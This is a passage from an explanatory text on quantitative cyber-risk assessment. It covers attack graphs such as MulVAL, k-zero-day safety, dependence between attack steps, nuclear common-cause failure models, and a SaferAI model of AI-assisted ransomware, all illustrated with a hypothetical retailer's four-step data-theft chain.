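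Researchers have also scored longer chains. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) draws attack trees for systems that contain language models and matches each step to published flaws of the same type. It combines the exploitability of all the steps on a path and counts impact only once, at the goal, which separates how hard the whole attack is from how much harm it does. This method could also score the retailer's password step from a published flaw, if a similar enough one exists, but the assessor would still have to find the path first.

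### Attack graphs, from hand-drawn maps to logical rules

Scanners in the 1990s also gave administrators lists of items to patch. Phillips and Swiler objected in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) that these tools did not identify linked attacks, which could be more harmful than separate ones.

Their alternative needs three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions each requires, such as a particular version of an operating system. A configuration file describes the machines and how they connect. An attacker profile lists the assumed attacker's skills and resources, such as an automated toolkit or physical access to the network. A program then links all the steps whose conditions hold into a graph. Each node is a stage of an attack, such as having an ordinary user's rights on a certain machine, and each edge is an action that leads from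 one stage to another. Any route through the graph is a possible attack, even if nobody has combined those steps before.

An edge can have a cost, a time or a chance of success. These values are estimates, so Phillips and Swiler wanted assessors to look at all the routes that are close to the best for the attacker, not just the single best one. The attacker profile is also useful now that attackers have AI agents, because an assessor can change the profile, keep the configuration file the same and compare the two graphs.

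The graphs were hard to produce. Red teams, who attack systems with permission, were drawing them by hand, which Sheyner and colleagues considered impractical beyond about a hundred nodes in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002). They generated the graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and reports those that break a given rule. But the graphs grew very quickly. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik cite an example with five machines and eight kinds of exploit, where the graph took two hours to produce and had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

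Three years later, *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented a much faster tool that reasons with facts and rules. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), MulVAL and its extensions are still a popular way to make attack graphs from network scans. The scanner supplies facts about each machine's flaws and the programs it runs. A public database adds what an attacker gains from each flaw, and the firewall settings show which machines can connect. The administrator enters who has accounts where and who may read which data.

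The original version of MulVAL has 24 rules, which describe general methods of attack and so don't need rewriting for every new flaw. Under one rule, an attacker who can send messages to a program with a certain kind of flaw can run code with that program's rights. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach any other machine that the network lets it connect to. Each conclusion is a new fact that may satisfy the conditions of another rule. MulVAL applies the rules until it can derive nothing more, then reports any access that the organisation's policy does not allow.

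### The same network as a graph

With suitable rules, the program would join the retailer's three weaknesses as follows:

1. The attacker can reach the web server, and the web server leaks the maintenance login. So the attacker has the login.
2. The attacker has the login and can reach the order service through the web server, and the service runs with an administrator's rights. So the attacker controls the internal server.
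3. The internal server stores the administrator's password. So the attacker has the password.
4. The internal server can connect to the database server, which accepts the same password. So the attacker controls the database server and can read the customer records.

The retailer's policy doesn't allow outsiders to read customer records, so the program reports a violation, along with the path that leads to it.

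*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) describes how MulVAL draws such a path. Rectangles are facts about the network, circles are the attacker's actions, and diamonds are the privileges the attacker gains. An action needs every fact and privilege that leads into it, like an AND node in an attack tree. A privilege that the attacker can gain through several actions works like an OR node.

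The 2005 version of MulVAL would have missed the first step of this path. It had no rules for flaws that leak information, because the public database recorded that a flaw could leak something but not what. It could handle 84% of the flaws that a standard catalogue listed for Red Hat Linux, but not leaks. The retailer's assessor would need to write one rule for leaked logins and another for reused passwords. This is a small job for someone who knows MulVAL's rule language, but a sixty-person firm may not employ anyone who does.

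Seeing the path changes which repair looks best. Fixing any of the three weaknesses breaks the path, and the easiest fix is to give the database server its own password. An assessor who sorted weaknesses by CVSS score would not have listed the shared password.

A graph can also show which repairs can wait. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a network with seven hundred users and found four flaws on the shared workstations. Only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three were in the operating system kernel, and an attacker could exploit them only with an account on the machine. The administrators trusted everyone who had an account, so they patched only the first flaw and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. This decision was sound only as long as nobody stole a user's password, because the other three flaws, like Copy Fail in 2026, could give anyone with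 an account full control.

### Attackers who never lose ground

MulVAL analysed 1,000 simulated machines in under 4 seconds and 2,000 in about 16 seconds. It is this fast largely because it assumes that an attacker never loses anything they have gained, and that no step they take prevents them from taking another. Ammann and colleagues had made this assumption, called monotonicity, explicit in 2002.

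The five-machine exercise shows why it helps to assume that facts can only change from false to true. Its model had 229 facts that could each be true or false, so there were 2<sup>229</sup> possible combinations, a 69-digit number. A model checker may have to handle a great many of them. Under the assumption, a program only has to find which facts can ever become true, and the order of the attacker's steps no longer matters. The program applies the rules repeatedly, and each useful round makes at least one more fact true, so there can be at most 229 such rounds. Ammann and colleagues' graph for the same problem needs at most 229 nodes.

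They admit that some real attacks break the assumption that an attacker's gains are permanent. An attacker who redirects traffic through a machine may use up its only free connection point, which prevents redirecting traffic to a second target. But a clever attacker can switch back and forth between the two targets, so treating the gain as permanent is close enough. Their laboratory had spent more than a year describing exploits from courses for penetration testers and had found none that fitted the assumption worse.

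A bigger omission is detection, which they state they do not model. If the retailer's staff noticed an intruder and unplugged the internal server within an hour, the path to the database would be gone, but the graph would still show it. An assessor therefore can't use this kind of graph to decide whether better monitoring is worth its price. The graph exaggerates the danger from a slow human intruder but is more accurate for an AI agent that can finish all four steps before anyone reacts.

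### MulVAL's predictions against two attack teams

In 2012, Swedish researchers tested how well MulVAL's graphs predicted real attacks (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015, *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*). Two teams of security specialists spent two days attacking the networks of eight invented organisations. MulVAL had predicted which of the 199 machines an attacker could take over completely.

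| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams did better on the machines that MulVAL had ruled out. All 34 successful attacks on those machines used flaws that the vulnerability scanner had missed. When the researchers added those flaws by hand, MulVAL still predicted only 7 of the 34, because it treated remotely exploited flaws as giving an attacker only limited rights, when these flaws gave full control. Once the researchers corrected that too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

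The 74 machines that MulVAL listed as possible to compromise but the teams failed to take are harder to interpret. Another team, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded. The networks were also unusual, with badly outdated software and simulated users who opened every attachment. Even so, the test gives reason to check a graph built from scanner data before trusting it. The eight networks together also produced almost 500,000 paths, far too many for a person to read.

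### Unknown flaws

Even a perfect scanner could report only flaws that somebody had already discovered. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) considers this the main weakness of attack graphs, because the greatest threat comes from zero-day flaws, which attackers know about before defenders do. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) models such a flaw as an extra edge that only the attacker can see. An attack graph can also omit connections that nobody recorded. If a technician opened a link from the web server to the database server and forgot to close it, the attacker has a shortcut that is missing from the retailer's graph.

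*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) simulated a defender who could check only some of the nodes in a graph, for example 75%, against an attacker who knew all of them. The defences worked less well than when the defender had full knowledge.

Attack graphs have some means of dealing with unknown attacks, although *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* claims they have none. In 2005, Ou and colleagues' program MulVAL could already assume an undiscovered flaw in one program after another and check whether any of them would open a path. With 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of software, it took 12 seconds to check each flaw on its own and 273 seconds to check every pair. The results show which programs the network relies on most, but not how likely those programs are to contain a flaw.

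*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) turns this idea into a measure for comparing networks by their exposure to unknown flaws. Others had regarded that exposure as unmeasurable. *k* is the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws that an attacker would need to reach a given asset. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely such flaws are.

The retailer's database now has a *k* of 0, because the three known weaknesses are enough to compromise it. If the retailer fixes them, and an outsider then needs one unknown flaw in the shop software, another in the order service and a third in the database software, *k* rises to 3. If a single unknown flaw in a shared operating system worked on all three machines, *k* would be only 1, because it counts different flaws rather than machines.

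Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues explain in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that a higher *k* should mean more security because an attacker is less likely to have many different unknown flaws available at once that all apply to the same network. They also point out two practical problems. Calculating *k* exactly is intractable, meaning the work can become impossibly large as networks grow, and the method assumes that the attack graph is complete.

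Cheap discovery weakens the link between *k* and security. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of holding a usable unknown flaw in any one program, and the flaws are independent. The chance of holding all the flaws needed is then that figure multiplied by itself for each extra flaw:

| Chance for one program | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
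| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |

Each additional unknown flaw that an attack requires makes it a hundred times less likely if such flaws are rare, but only halves its chance if they are easy to find. It is also doubtful that the discoveries are independent, since the same capable AI agent would make them all. Bayesian attack graphs, which Kordy and colleagues include in their survey, can represent this dependence.

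Costs change in a similar way. At the earlier price of $40,000 per flaw, three unknown flaws cost $120,000, more than the $20,000 a thief would get for the retailer's customer records. At a tenth of that price, they cost $12,000, and the theft could be profitable. The retailer's *k* would be 3 in both cases. Comparing *k* is still useful when choosing between two network designs, since 3 is still better than 1. But a retailer that decided years ago that a *k* of 2 was safe enough should reconsider.

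### Attack graphs for AI testing agents

AI agents now test networks for their owners, and some researchers are giving these agents attack graphs. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, built a program that runs three modern scanners and translates their findings into facts for MulVAL. Language models wrote the rules in advance, some from ATT&CK techniques and some from common website weaknesses. The program then passes the resulting attack graph to a testing agent.

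They tried it on 54 web-hacking exercises with known solutions. The median time to produce a graph was 24.9 seconds, and every graph contained a path to the attacker's goal, though often the wrong one. The graph covered every kind of flaw that a player has to exploit to win in 28 exercises, only some of them in 2, and none in 24. On average, 83.9% of the paths had nothing to do with the known solution, although a few of these may have been real alternatives that nobody had written down. Only four exercises needed two kinds of flaw, as a chain often does, and the graph covered both in one of them. Stevanovic and Wachter did not test whether agents perform better with the graphs.

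An assessor given one of these graphs would see a complete route to the goal and could easily assume an attacker would use it. In nearly half the exercises, fixing the flaws on the graph could have left the real route open.

Another system lets the agent build the graph as it works. Dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, argues that agents lose track of long attacks because they keep their findings as a flat list in a limited working memory. His system instead stores the findings in a graph database, with links that record what each one requires and makes possible. The agent can then query the database for the shortest path from its current position to its goal.

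The system gives every finding two ratings, one for its severity alone and one for the paths it opens. On an invented company network, three findings rated Medium alone became Critical once the database showed that they led to control of the whole network. The agent also had about 98% less text to process when it retrieved an eight-step path from the database than when it reread all its notes. These figures come from a single run, and dos Santos presents them as an illustration. He did not examine how reliably an agent turns raw scanner output into correct entries, and mistakes in interpreting such information contributed to the problems in the Swedish test.

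With tools like these, the retailer could redraw its graph every night and after each change to the firewall, which would add any new software and connections that the scanners detected. But a scan for flawed software will not reveal the reused password, and in the original MulVAL the administrator enters the facts about accounts by hand. If nobody records that one password opens both servers, every new graph will still stop at the internal server.

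## Are the steps independent? A calculation for a four-step data theft

A basic attack graph shows that a path to the customer records exists, but not how likely an attacker is to complete it. To estimate that, the furniture retailer's assessor could take the technical route in the attack tree and replace the prices of its four steps with probabilities. Suppose one attacker in five could complete any given step if placed at the start of it. This figure of 0.2 is invented and is the same for every step only to keep the arithmetic simple.

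If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 16 thefts for every 10,000 attackers.

But the four figures alone don't imply this result. If the same fifth of attackers can complete every step, the chance is 0.2, which is the maximum because nobody can complete the chain without completing each step. If attackers are specialists, with a different fifth able to complete each step, nobody completes the chain and the chance is 0. An assessor who doesn't know how the steps are related can therefore say only that the chance is between 0 and 0.2, and 0.0016 is very close to the bottom of that range.

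Two events are positively dependent if each makes the other more likely, and negatively dependent if each makes the other less likely. In his risk assessment lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand considers positive dependence more relevant in most analyses. He is writing about equipment, but the same is probably true of attackers.

### A few capable attackers

Suppose 10% of attackers are highly capable and pass each step with probability 0.9. For the average to stay at 0.2, the other 90% must pass each step with probability 0.122. Within each group, the steps are independent. The chance of a theft is then

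0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.122⁴ = 0.0656 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.066.

This is 6.6%, about 41 times the first estimate, although every step is exactly as hard on average as before. Following 10,000 attackers through the chain shows why:

| Still in the attack after | Capable | Others | Total | Total if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Finding a flaw | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
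| Gaining rights | 810 | 134 | 944 | 400 |
| Moving to the database | 729 | 16 | 745 | 80 |
| Extracting the data | 656 | 2 | 658 | 16 |

By the third step, nearly everyone left is capable, and the 0.2 that described the original crowd no longer describes them.

Since capable attackers commit almost all the thefts, the risk rises in proportion to their share of all attackers. If AI agents made 30% of attackers capable instead of 10%, the average chance of success at each step would rise from 0.2 to 0.36, while the chance of a theft would triple to 19.7%. Estimating how many attackers could complete every step is therefore more useful to the assessor than refining the average difficulty of each step.

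When an attacker needs only one of several alternatives, positive dependence makes success less likely. Suppose there are four ways into the office network, each with a 0.2 chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. With the same mix of capable and other attackers, it is 0.47. The average number of successes per attacker is the same in both cases, but capable attackers often have several when they need only one. In a chain, an attacker needs every step to succeed, so concentrating the successes in a few people makes theft more likely. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the risk at an attack tree's AND nodes and overestimate it at its OR nodes, and no single safety margin at the root corrects both errors.

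### Retries and detection

So far, the calculation has given each attacker one try at each step. An AI agent can retry for very little money, and how much this raises its chance of success depends on whether it has to start again from the first step.

If the steps are again independent, with a 0.2 chance of success per try, an attacker who makes ten attempts at the whole chain, starting over after every failure, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰ = 0.016. An attacker who keeps earlier progress and makes up to ten tries at each step passes a step with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, and completes the chain with probability 0.89⁴ = 0.63. Both attackers can make at most forty tries, but the second is 40 times as likely to succeed. Measures that undo an intruder's progress, such as regularly rebuilding office computers and cancelling old logins, are therefore valuable even if they make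 no single step harder.

Tries can also give the attacker away. Suppose each one has a 0.2 chance of success, a 0.05 chance of detection that ends the attack, and otherwise changes nothing. If the attacker continues until one of the first two happens, the chance of passing a step is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8,

and the chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. With a 0.2 chance of detection per try, the attacker passes each step with probability 0.5 and the chain with probability 0.06. (A limit of ten tries per step would lower the 0.41 to 0.32 and hardly change the 0.06.) Only the ratio of success to detection matters here, so doubling the chance of catching each try helps exactly as much as halving its chance of success.

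Speed can undo this protection. If the chance that staff notice an intruder depends on time elapsed rather than the number of tries, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person cuts the chance of detection per try from 0.2 to about 0.02. The chance of a theft then rises from 0.06 to 0.68.

All these figures assume that failures are bad luck. But a try may fail because the step is closed, for instance because the server has no usable flaw, and repeating it won't open it. Three explanations of the same 0.2 give very different results:

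| Why one try in five succeeds | Chain, one try per step | Chain, ten tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure is bad luck | 0.0016 | 0.63 |
| The step is open in 40% of networks, and half of all tries at an open step succeed | 0.0016 | 0.026 |
| The step is open in 20% of networks, and every try at an open step succeeds | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

A penetration test that tries each step once can't distinguish these cases, so the testers should repeat failed steps, preferably with different methods. A hundred runs of one AI model may all miss the same weakness, but an attacker who changes method after a failure may find it.

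Repeated tries at a step are alternatives, like the four ways into the network, and a common cause reduces the chance that at least one succeeds. If the 10,000 attackers in the earlier table each had ten tries at every step, the chain would succeed 35% of the time, compared with 63% if they all had the average chance. Assuming independence therefore greatly understates the risk from attackers with a single try, but can overstate it for attackers with many.

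### How nuclear engineers learned to look for common causes

Attack trees took their arithmetic from fault trees, in which engineers combine the probabilities of basic events, such as a pump failing, to calculate the chance that the whole system fails. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) treats the calculations on both kinds of tree as cases of the same mathematics. For both, analysts usually make the assumption that Kordy and colleagues mention, that the leaves are independent.

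Nuclear reactors have backup systems, so several must fail before a serious accident happens. If an accident requires three independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its probability is one in a million. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) uses this example to explain the appeal of backups, and then explains why a common cause can make them fail together.

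On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several systems that were supposed to be independent. The plant's design required the cables of backup systems to be kept apart so that one fire could not destroy them all, but the builders had violated this requirement. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

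The last four valves shared one supply of compressed air, which had run out. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published later that year, treated the time of failure as random and estimated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remark that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of driving 500 miles on the next. An assessor who treats a closed step as bad luck makes a similar mistake by assigning a probability to something that has a definite cause.

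The study did try to allow for dependence. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, describe its method. The study took the independent product as the lowest plausible value and the smallest single probability as the highest. It ruled out negative dependence, which is why its lower limit was the product and not 0. In the usual case, it then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two limits multiplied together. For the retailer's chain, this gives

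√(0.0016 × 0.2) = 0.018.

That is eleven times the independent estimate, but less than a third of the 6.6% that results from a small group of capable attackers. Lewis and colleagues called the geometric mean arbitrary. Samanta and Mitra add that it is most misleading when the independent product is absurdly low, because the low product lowers the estimate too. Long chains of difficult steps produce such low products.

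Samanta and Mitra studied one person performing similar tasks in sequence, such as an operator who tests three pairs of valves and forgets to reopen any of them. An error on the first pair makes an error on the second more likely, because the same person is following the same procedure. This case resembles an attack more closely than a fire does, because one actor, or one AI model, also carries out all the steps in an attack chain.

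### The beta factor

A popular way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which Fleming developed at Gulf General Atomic, a nuclear company. It divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those with a shared cause that disables all the similar components together. Beta is the shared fraction:

β = rate of common-cause failures ÷ rate of all failures.

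Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each pump's 1% comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent. The chance of losing both is approximately

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

about eleven times higher. Adding a third pump makes the independent estimate one in a million, but in the beta-factor model the chance of losing all three is still about one in a thousand. The third pump hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Lecture slides by Zio (2025) warn that ignoring such dependence leads to "gross underestimation of risk".

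The model is crude because it can't represent a shared cause that disables only some components, such as an event that stops two pumps out of three. Rausand also points out that, because the model keeps the total failure rate fixed, an engineer who reduces β by removing a shared cause appears to have made independent failures more frequent.

For the retailer's four steps, a β of 0.1 means that a tenth of the successes at each step come from attackers who would pass all four. The chain then succeeds about 2.1% of the time. A β of 0.2 gives 4.1%, and a β of about a third matches the 6.6%. Fleming and a colleague found values between 0.1 and 0.2 for six types of nuclear component, but there is no reason to expect the same values for thieves.

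### Repairs for security assessments

The simplest fix, for four steps as for two, is to estimate each step's probability only among attackers who have completed the previous steps. In the table of 10,000 attackers, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.47, 0.79 and 0.88, and their product is the correct 0.066. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies conditional probabilities like these. An assessor can also ask a penetration tester a plain question such as "Of the intruders who already have an administrator's rights, how many could reach the database server?"

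For computer networks with many attack paths, researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the chance of another. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When an analyst learns that one fact is true, a program can update the probabilities of the others. Liu and Man turned attack graphs into Bayesian networks in 2005, and Frigault and Wang later used such graphs to measure network security.

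*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that a security team could update during an attack. The model has nodes for machines, attack steps, the conditions each step needs and the sensors that might detect it. Each sensor has a false-alarm rate and a missed-attack rate. The model counts a machine as compromised if at least one step against it has succeeded, and it includes a small chance of compromise by an unknown method. When a sensor raises an alarm, the program recalculates the risk to every other machine.

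A Bayesian network can't contain a loop of arrows, but two computers in one office can often attack each other, which would create one. Aguessy and colleagues solve this by recording in each node the path that led to it, which requires many more nodes.

Updating would help the retailer. Suppose its staff discover an intruder who has already found a flaw and gained administrator rights. If the steps were independent, the intruder would have a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of finishing. In the table, however, 70% of the attackers who get this far (658 of 944) go on to steal the data. The retailer should disconnect the database server at once, even if that stops sales for the afternoon.

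But a Bayesian network includes only the dependencies that somebody draws. In Aguessy and colleagues' model, an attacker must control one machine before attacking the next, so the network represents the order of the steps. The conditions for different steps, such as successfully exploiting a particular flaw, have no arrows leading into them, so they are independent of each other. If the retailer's four steps each had a condition with probability 0.2, the network would give the whole chain a probability of at most 0.0016. To get 0.066, the assessor would have to add a node for the attacker's ability, with an arrow to every step.

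Converting an attack tree to a Bayesian network has the same drawback. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) does this for a car's entertainment system. The tree's leaves become starting nodes, and its AND and OR nodes become nodes that depend on them. Starting nodes in a Bayesian network are independent of one another, so the conversion alone keeps the tree's assumption that its leaves are independent.

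*A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, 2014) combines an attack-defence tree, which shows countermeasures as well as attacks, with a Bayesian network. The tree records which combinations of actions achieve the goal, and the network records how the actions affect each other's chances. The two parts stay separate, so the retailer's assessor could keep the existing tree and add arrows in the network only between actions that seem related.

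### Can anyone estimate the extra numbers?

A sceptical assessor might reply that the original 0.2 was already a guess, and that these methods require more guesses. A full description of how four steps that either succeed or fail depend on each other requires 2⁴ − 1 = 15 probabilities. Ten steps require 1,023, and nobody has the data on attackers to estimate the probabilities in either case.

Even nuclear safety, which has much better data, relies on judgement. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that several countries started in 1994 because no single country had seen enough common-cause failures. Its members operate 202 reactor units, nearly half the world's total. The database holds 2,197 common-cause events, but every backup component failed in only 173 of them. According to NRC's *Common Cause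 Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the people who build its plant models decide which components belong together partly from experience and expectation. To avoid underestimating common causes, some of them counted the same generators in several groups, which can overstate the risk.

Security assessors have no comparable database, and attackers change their tools far more often than power plants replace pumps. Aguessy and colleagues derive the chance of exploiting a flaw from its CVSS ratings because they have no better source. They let the security team set the chance that an attack starts from a given place, and suggest 0.7 for the internet and 0.1 for a production database server.

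The objection is a good argument against elaborate models, but it doesn't favour independence, which is also an estimate. An assessor who multiplies four unconditional figures has assumed that β is exactly zero, and has no more data for that value than for any other. Nor do the simpler repairs need many numbers. Conditional probabilities for the retailer's chain require four, the same as before, though they are harder to judge. The model with two groups of attackers requires three, and the assessor can vary the most doubtful one, the share of capable attackers, while keeping the average at 0.2:

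| Share of attackers who are capable | Chance of completing the chain | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 9 times |
| 5% | 3.3% | 21 times |
| 10% | 6.6% | 41 times |
| 20% | 13.1% | 82 times |

An assessor who can say only that the share is between 2% and 20% should report a range of 1.4% to 13%. That range is wide, but the estimate that assumes independent steps lies well below it. Lewis and colleagues similarly advised the NRC that analysts with poor data should use limits and state what they don't know "without pressure to quantify". They also found the fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although they judged that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

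### When several controls fail to the same ability

Organisations often protect valuable data with several layers of controls, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The layers work as intended only if beating one doesn't make it much easier to beat the next.

Suppose the retailer adds a fifth control to its four, and one attacker in five can defeat it. An assessor who assumes independence would expect any such control to reduce the risk to a fifth of its previous level. If the new control resembles the old ones, so that capable attackers pass it with probability 0.9, the chance of a theft falls only from 6.6% to 5.9%. If capable attackers have the same 0.2 chance of passing it as other attackers, the chance of a theft falls to 1.3%.

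Controls of the second kind depend on something other than the attacker's skill. The retailer could move former customers' records to a disk that it connects one day in five. An intruder who gets in and out within a day has a 0.2 chance of finding the disk connected, however good their tools are. An intruder could stay until the disk is connected, but would risk detection in the meantime.

To find controls that might fail together, Rausand recommends looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. For each pair of controls, the retailer can ask what an attacker who had beaten the first could use against the second. The attacker might have a password that works on both, or an administrator's account that can switch off the monitoring. The attacker might also have an AI agent that is good at finding software flaws. Every control that relies on flawless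 software would then be weak against that attacker, even if the programs have nothing in common.

Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent shared failures. The NRC notes that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. It describes a plant where a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump both failed in 1998 because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, the retailer could buy security products from two rival companies, and one administrator could make the same mistake when setting up both. Chatri and colleagues report that human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing faults, are the main cause of complete common-cause failures.

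Separating controls isn't always the best use of money. Samanta and Mitra found that in many cases, making individual failures rarer and using a different type of system may be better than trying to reduce the dependence between failures. For the retailer, halving capable attackers' chance of success at a single step, from 0.9 to 0.45, would halve the risk of a theft. Halving only the other attackers' chance at that step would make almost no difference, because they commit only 2 of the 658 thefts. A test of a new control should therefore use the most capable testers and AI agents the retailer can afford.

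## A quantitative model of AI-assisted ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to restore them. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, tried to calculate how much AI adds to the damage from ransomware and other attacks. Their report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, has co-authors at the technology company Cisco, the research organisation RAND and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. It covers nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a leading state's best spying unit. In each scenario,

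expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The result covers every victim of a certain kind, whereas the furniture retailer's attack tree covered one company. The formula also separates four ways AI could increase the risk. AI could bring in new attackers, let each one attack more often, make attacks more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack more harmful.

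### Ransomware against smaller firms

In the most fully documented scenario, groups of about ten criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, slightly larger than the retailer. Each group has about $1 million and rents its ransomware from a bigger criminal operation. The group gets in through a known flaw in software that the victim has exposed to the internet. It copies the victim's files before encrypting them, so that it can also threaten to publish them (double extortion).

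Murray and colleagues begin with a baseline, which describes attackers who have no useful AI:

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Not given |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

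Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million a year.

Many of these numbers rest on chains of assumptions. The estimate of the number of groups, for example, starts from 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware. The further assumptions are that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

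The authors calculate that a group has time for about 150 attempts a year. Two other calculations, based on how many successes criminals seem to achieve and how many they need to stay motivated, give 350 and 400. The authors settle on 200. However, both higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, those figures would be about 550 and 625, so 200 looks low.

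One check on the model is to scale its ransoms up to all affiliates, which gives about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the ransoms are roughly the right size, but they make up only a fifth of the damage, and the total could be close even if two factors are wrong, because their errors could cancel out.

### Tactics instead of an attack tree

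Murray and colleagues considered drawing a detailed attack tree for a typical network but rejected the idea for three reasons. Victims' networks vary too much for a single network to represent how AI helps against all of them. Data on particular network set-ups are sparse. A tree would also need so many estimates, including how its steps depend on each other, that experts might be unable to supply them.

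The first reason doesn't apply to the retailer, which has only one network to assess, but the other two are good reasons to keep its tree small.

The model uses tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, which listed 14 at the time. It includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack and no other estimate already covers it. For example, it has no separate figure for hiding from defences, because an attacker who is bad at hiding will do worse at running code and moving through the network. It assigns a 100% chance of success to studying victims and preparing tools, because an attack that fails at either never starts.

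That leaves nine tactics that can fail, with these probabilities of success: getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining rights (70%), mapping the network (85%), moving through it (65%), gathering the data (90%), keeping contact with the compromised machines (90%), extracting the data (85%) and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that all nine succeed.

The model splits tactics into techniques where useful. It combines these with AND and OR, as in an attack tree, and adds a third operator, CHOICE, for alternatives of which the attacker can try only one. But the model has a single route through the tactics, so it can't show an attacker giving up on one route and taking another.

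### Does a benchmark score account for dependence?

As in the retailer's chain, each probability should be conditional on the steps before it, so the chance of completing the attack is

P(s<sub>1</sub>) × P(s<sub>2</sub> given s<sub>1</sub>) × P(s<sub>3</sub> given s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>) × …

where s<sub>1</sub> is success at the first tactic, s<sub>2</sub> success at the second, and so on. Murray and colleagues ask experts for something simpler,

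P(s<sub>i</sub> given s<sub>i−1</sub> and B),

where B is the score of the attackers' AI on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They argue that looking back one step is enough because an attacker who fails at any step fails altogether.

This shortcut is correct if success at a tactic means having completed everything up to that point. If it means only being able to perform that tactic, the shortcut can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example where 10% of attackers were highly capable, 47% of those who could pass a given step could also pass any other given step. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 gives 2.1%, about a third of the correct 6.6%, because the shortcut accounts for only the most recent success at each step.

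The baseline estimates are mostly free of this mistake. The 65% for moving through the network is conditional on the attacker having already gained extra rights, and the 80% for encryption is based on how much the attacker controls by then. The experts who later adjusted these figures for AI may not all have read the question the same way.

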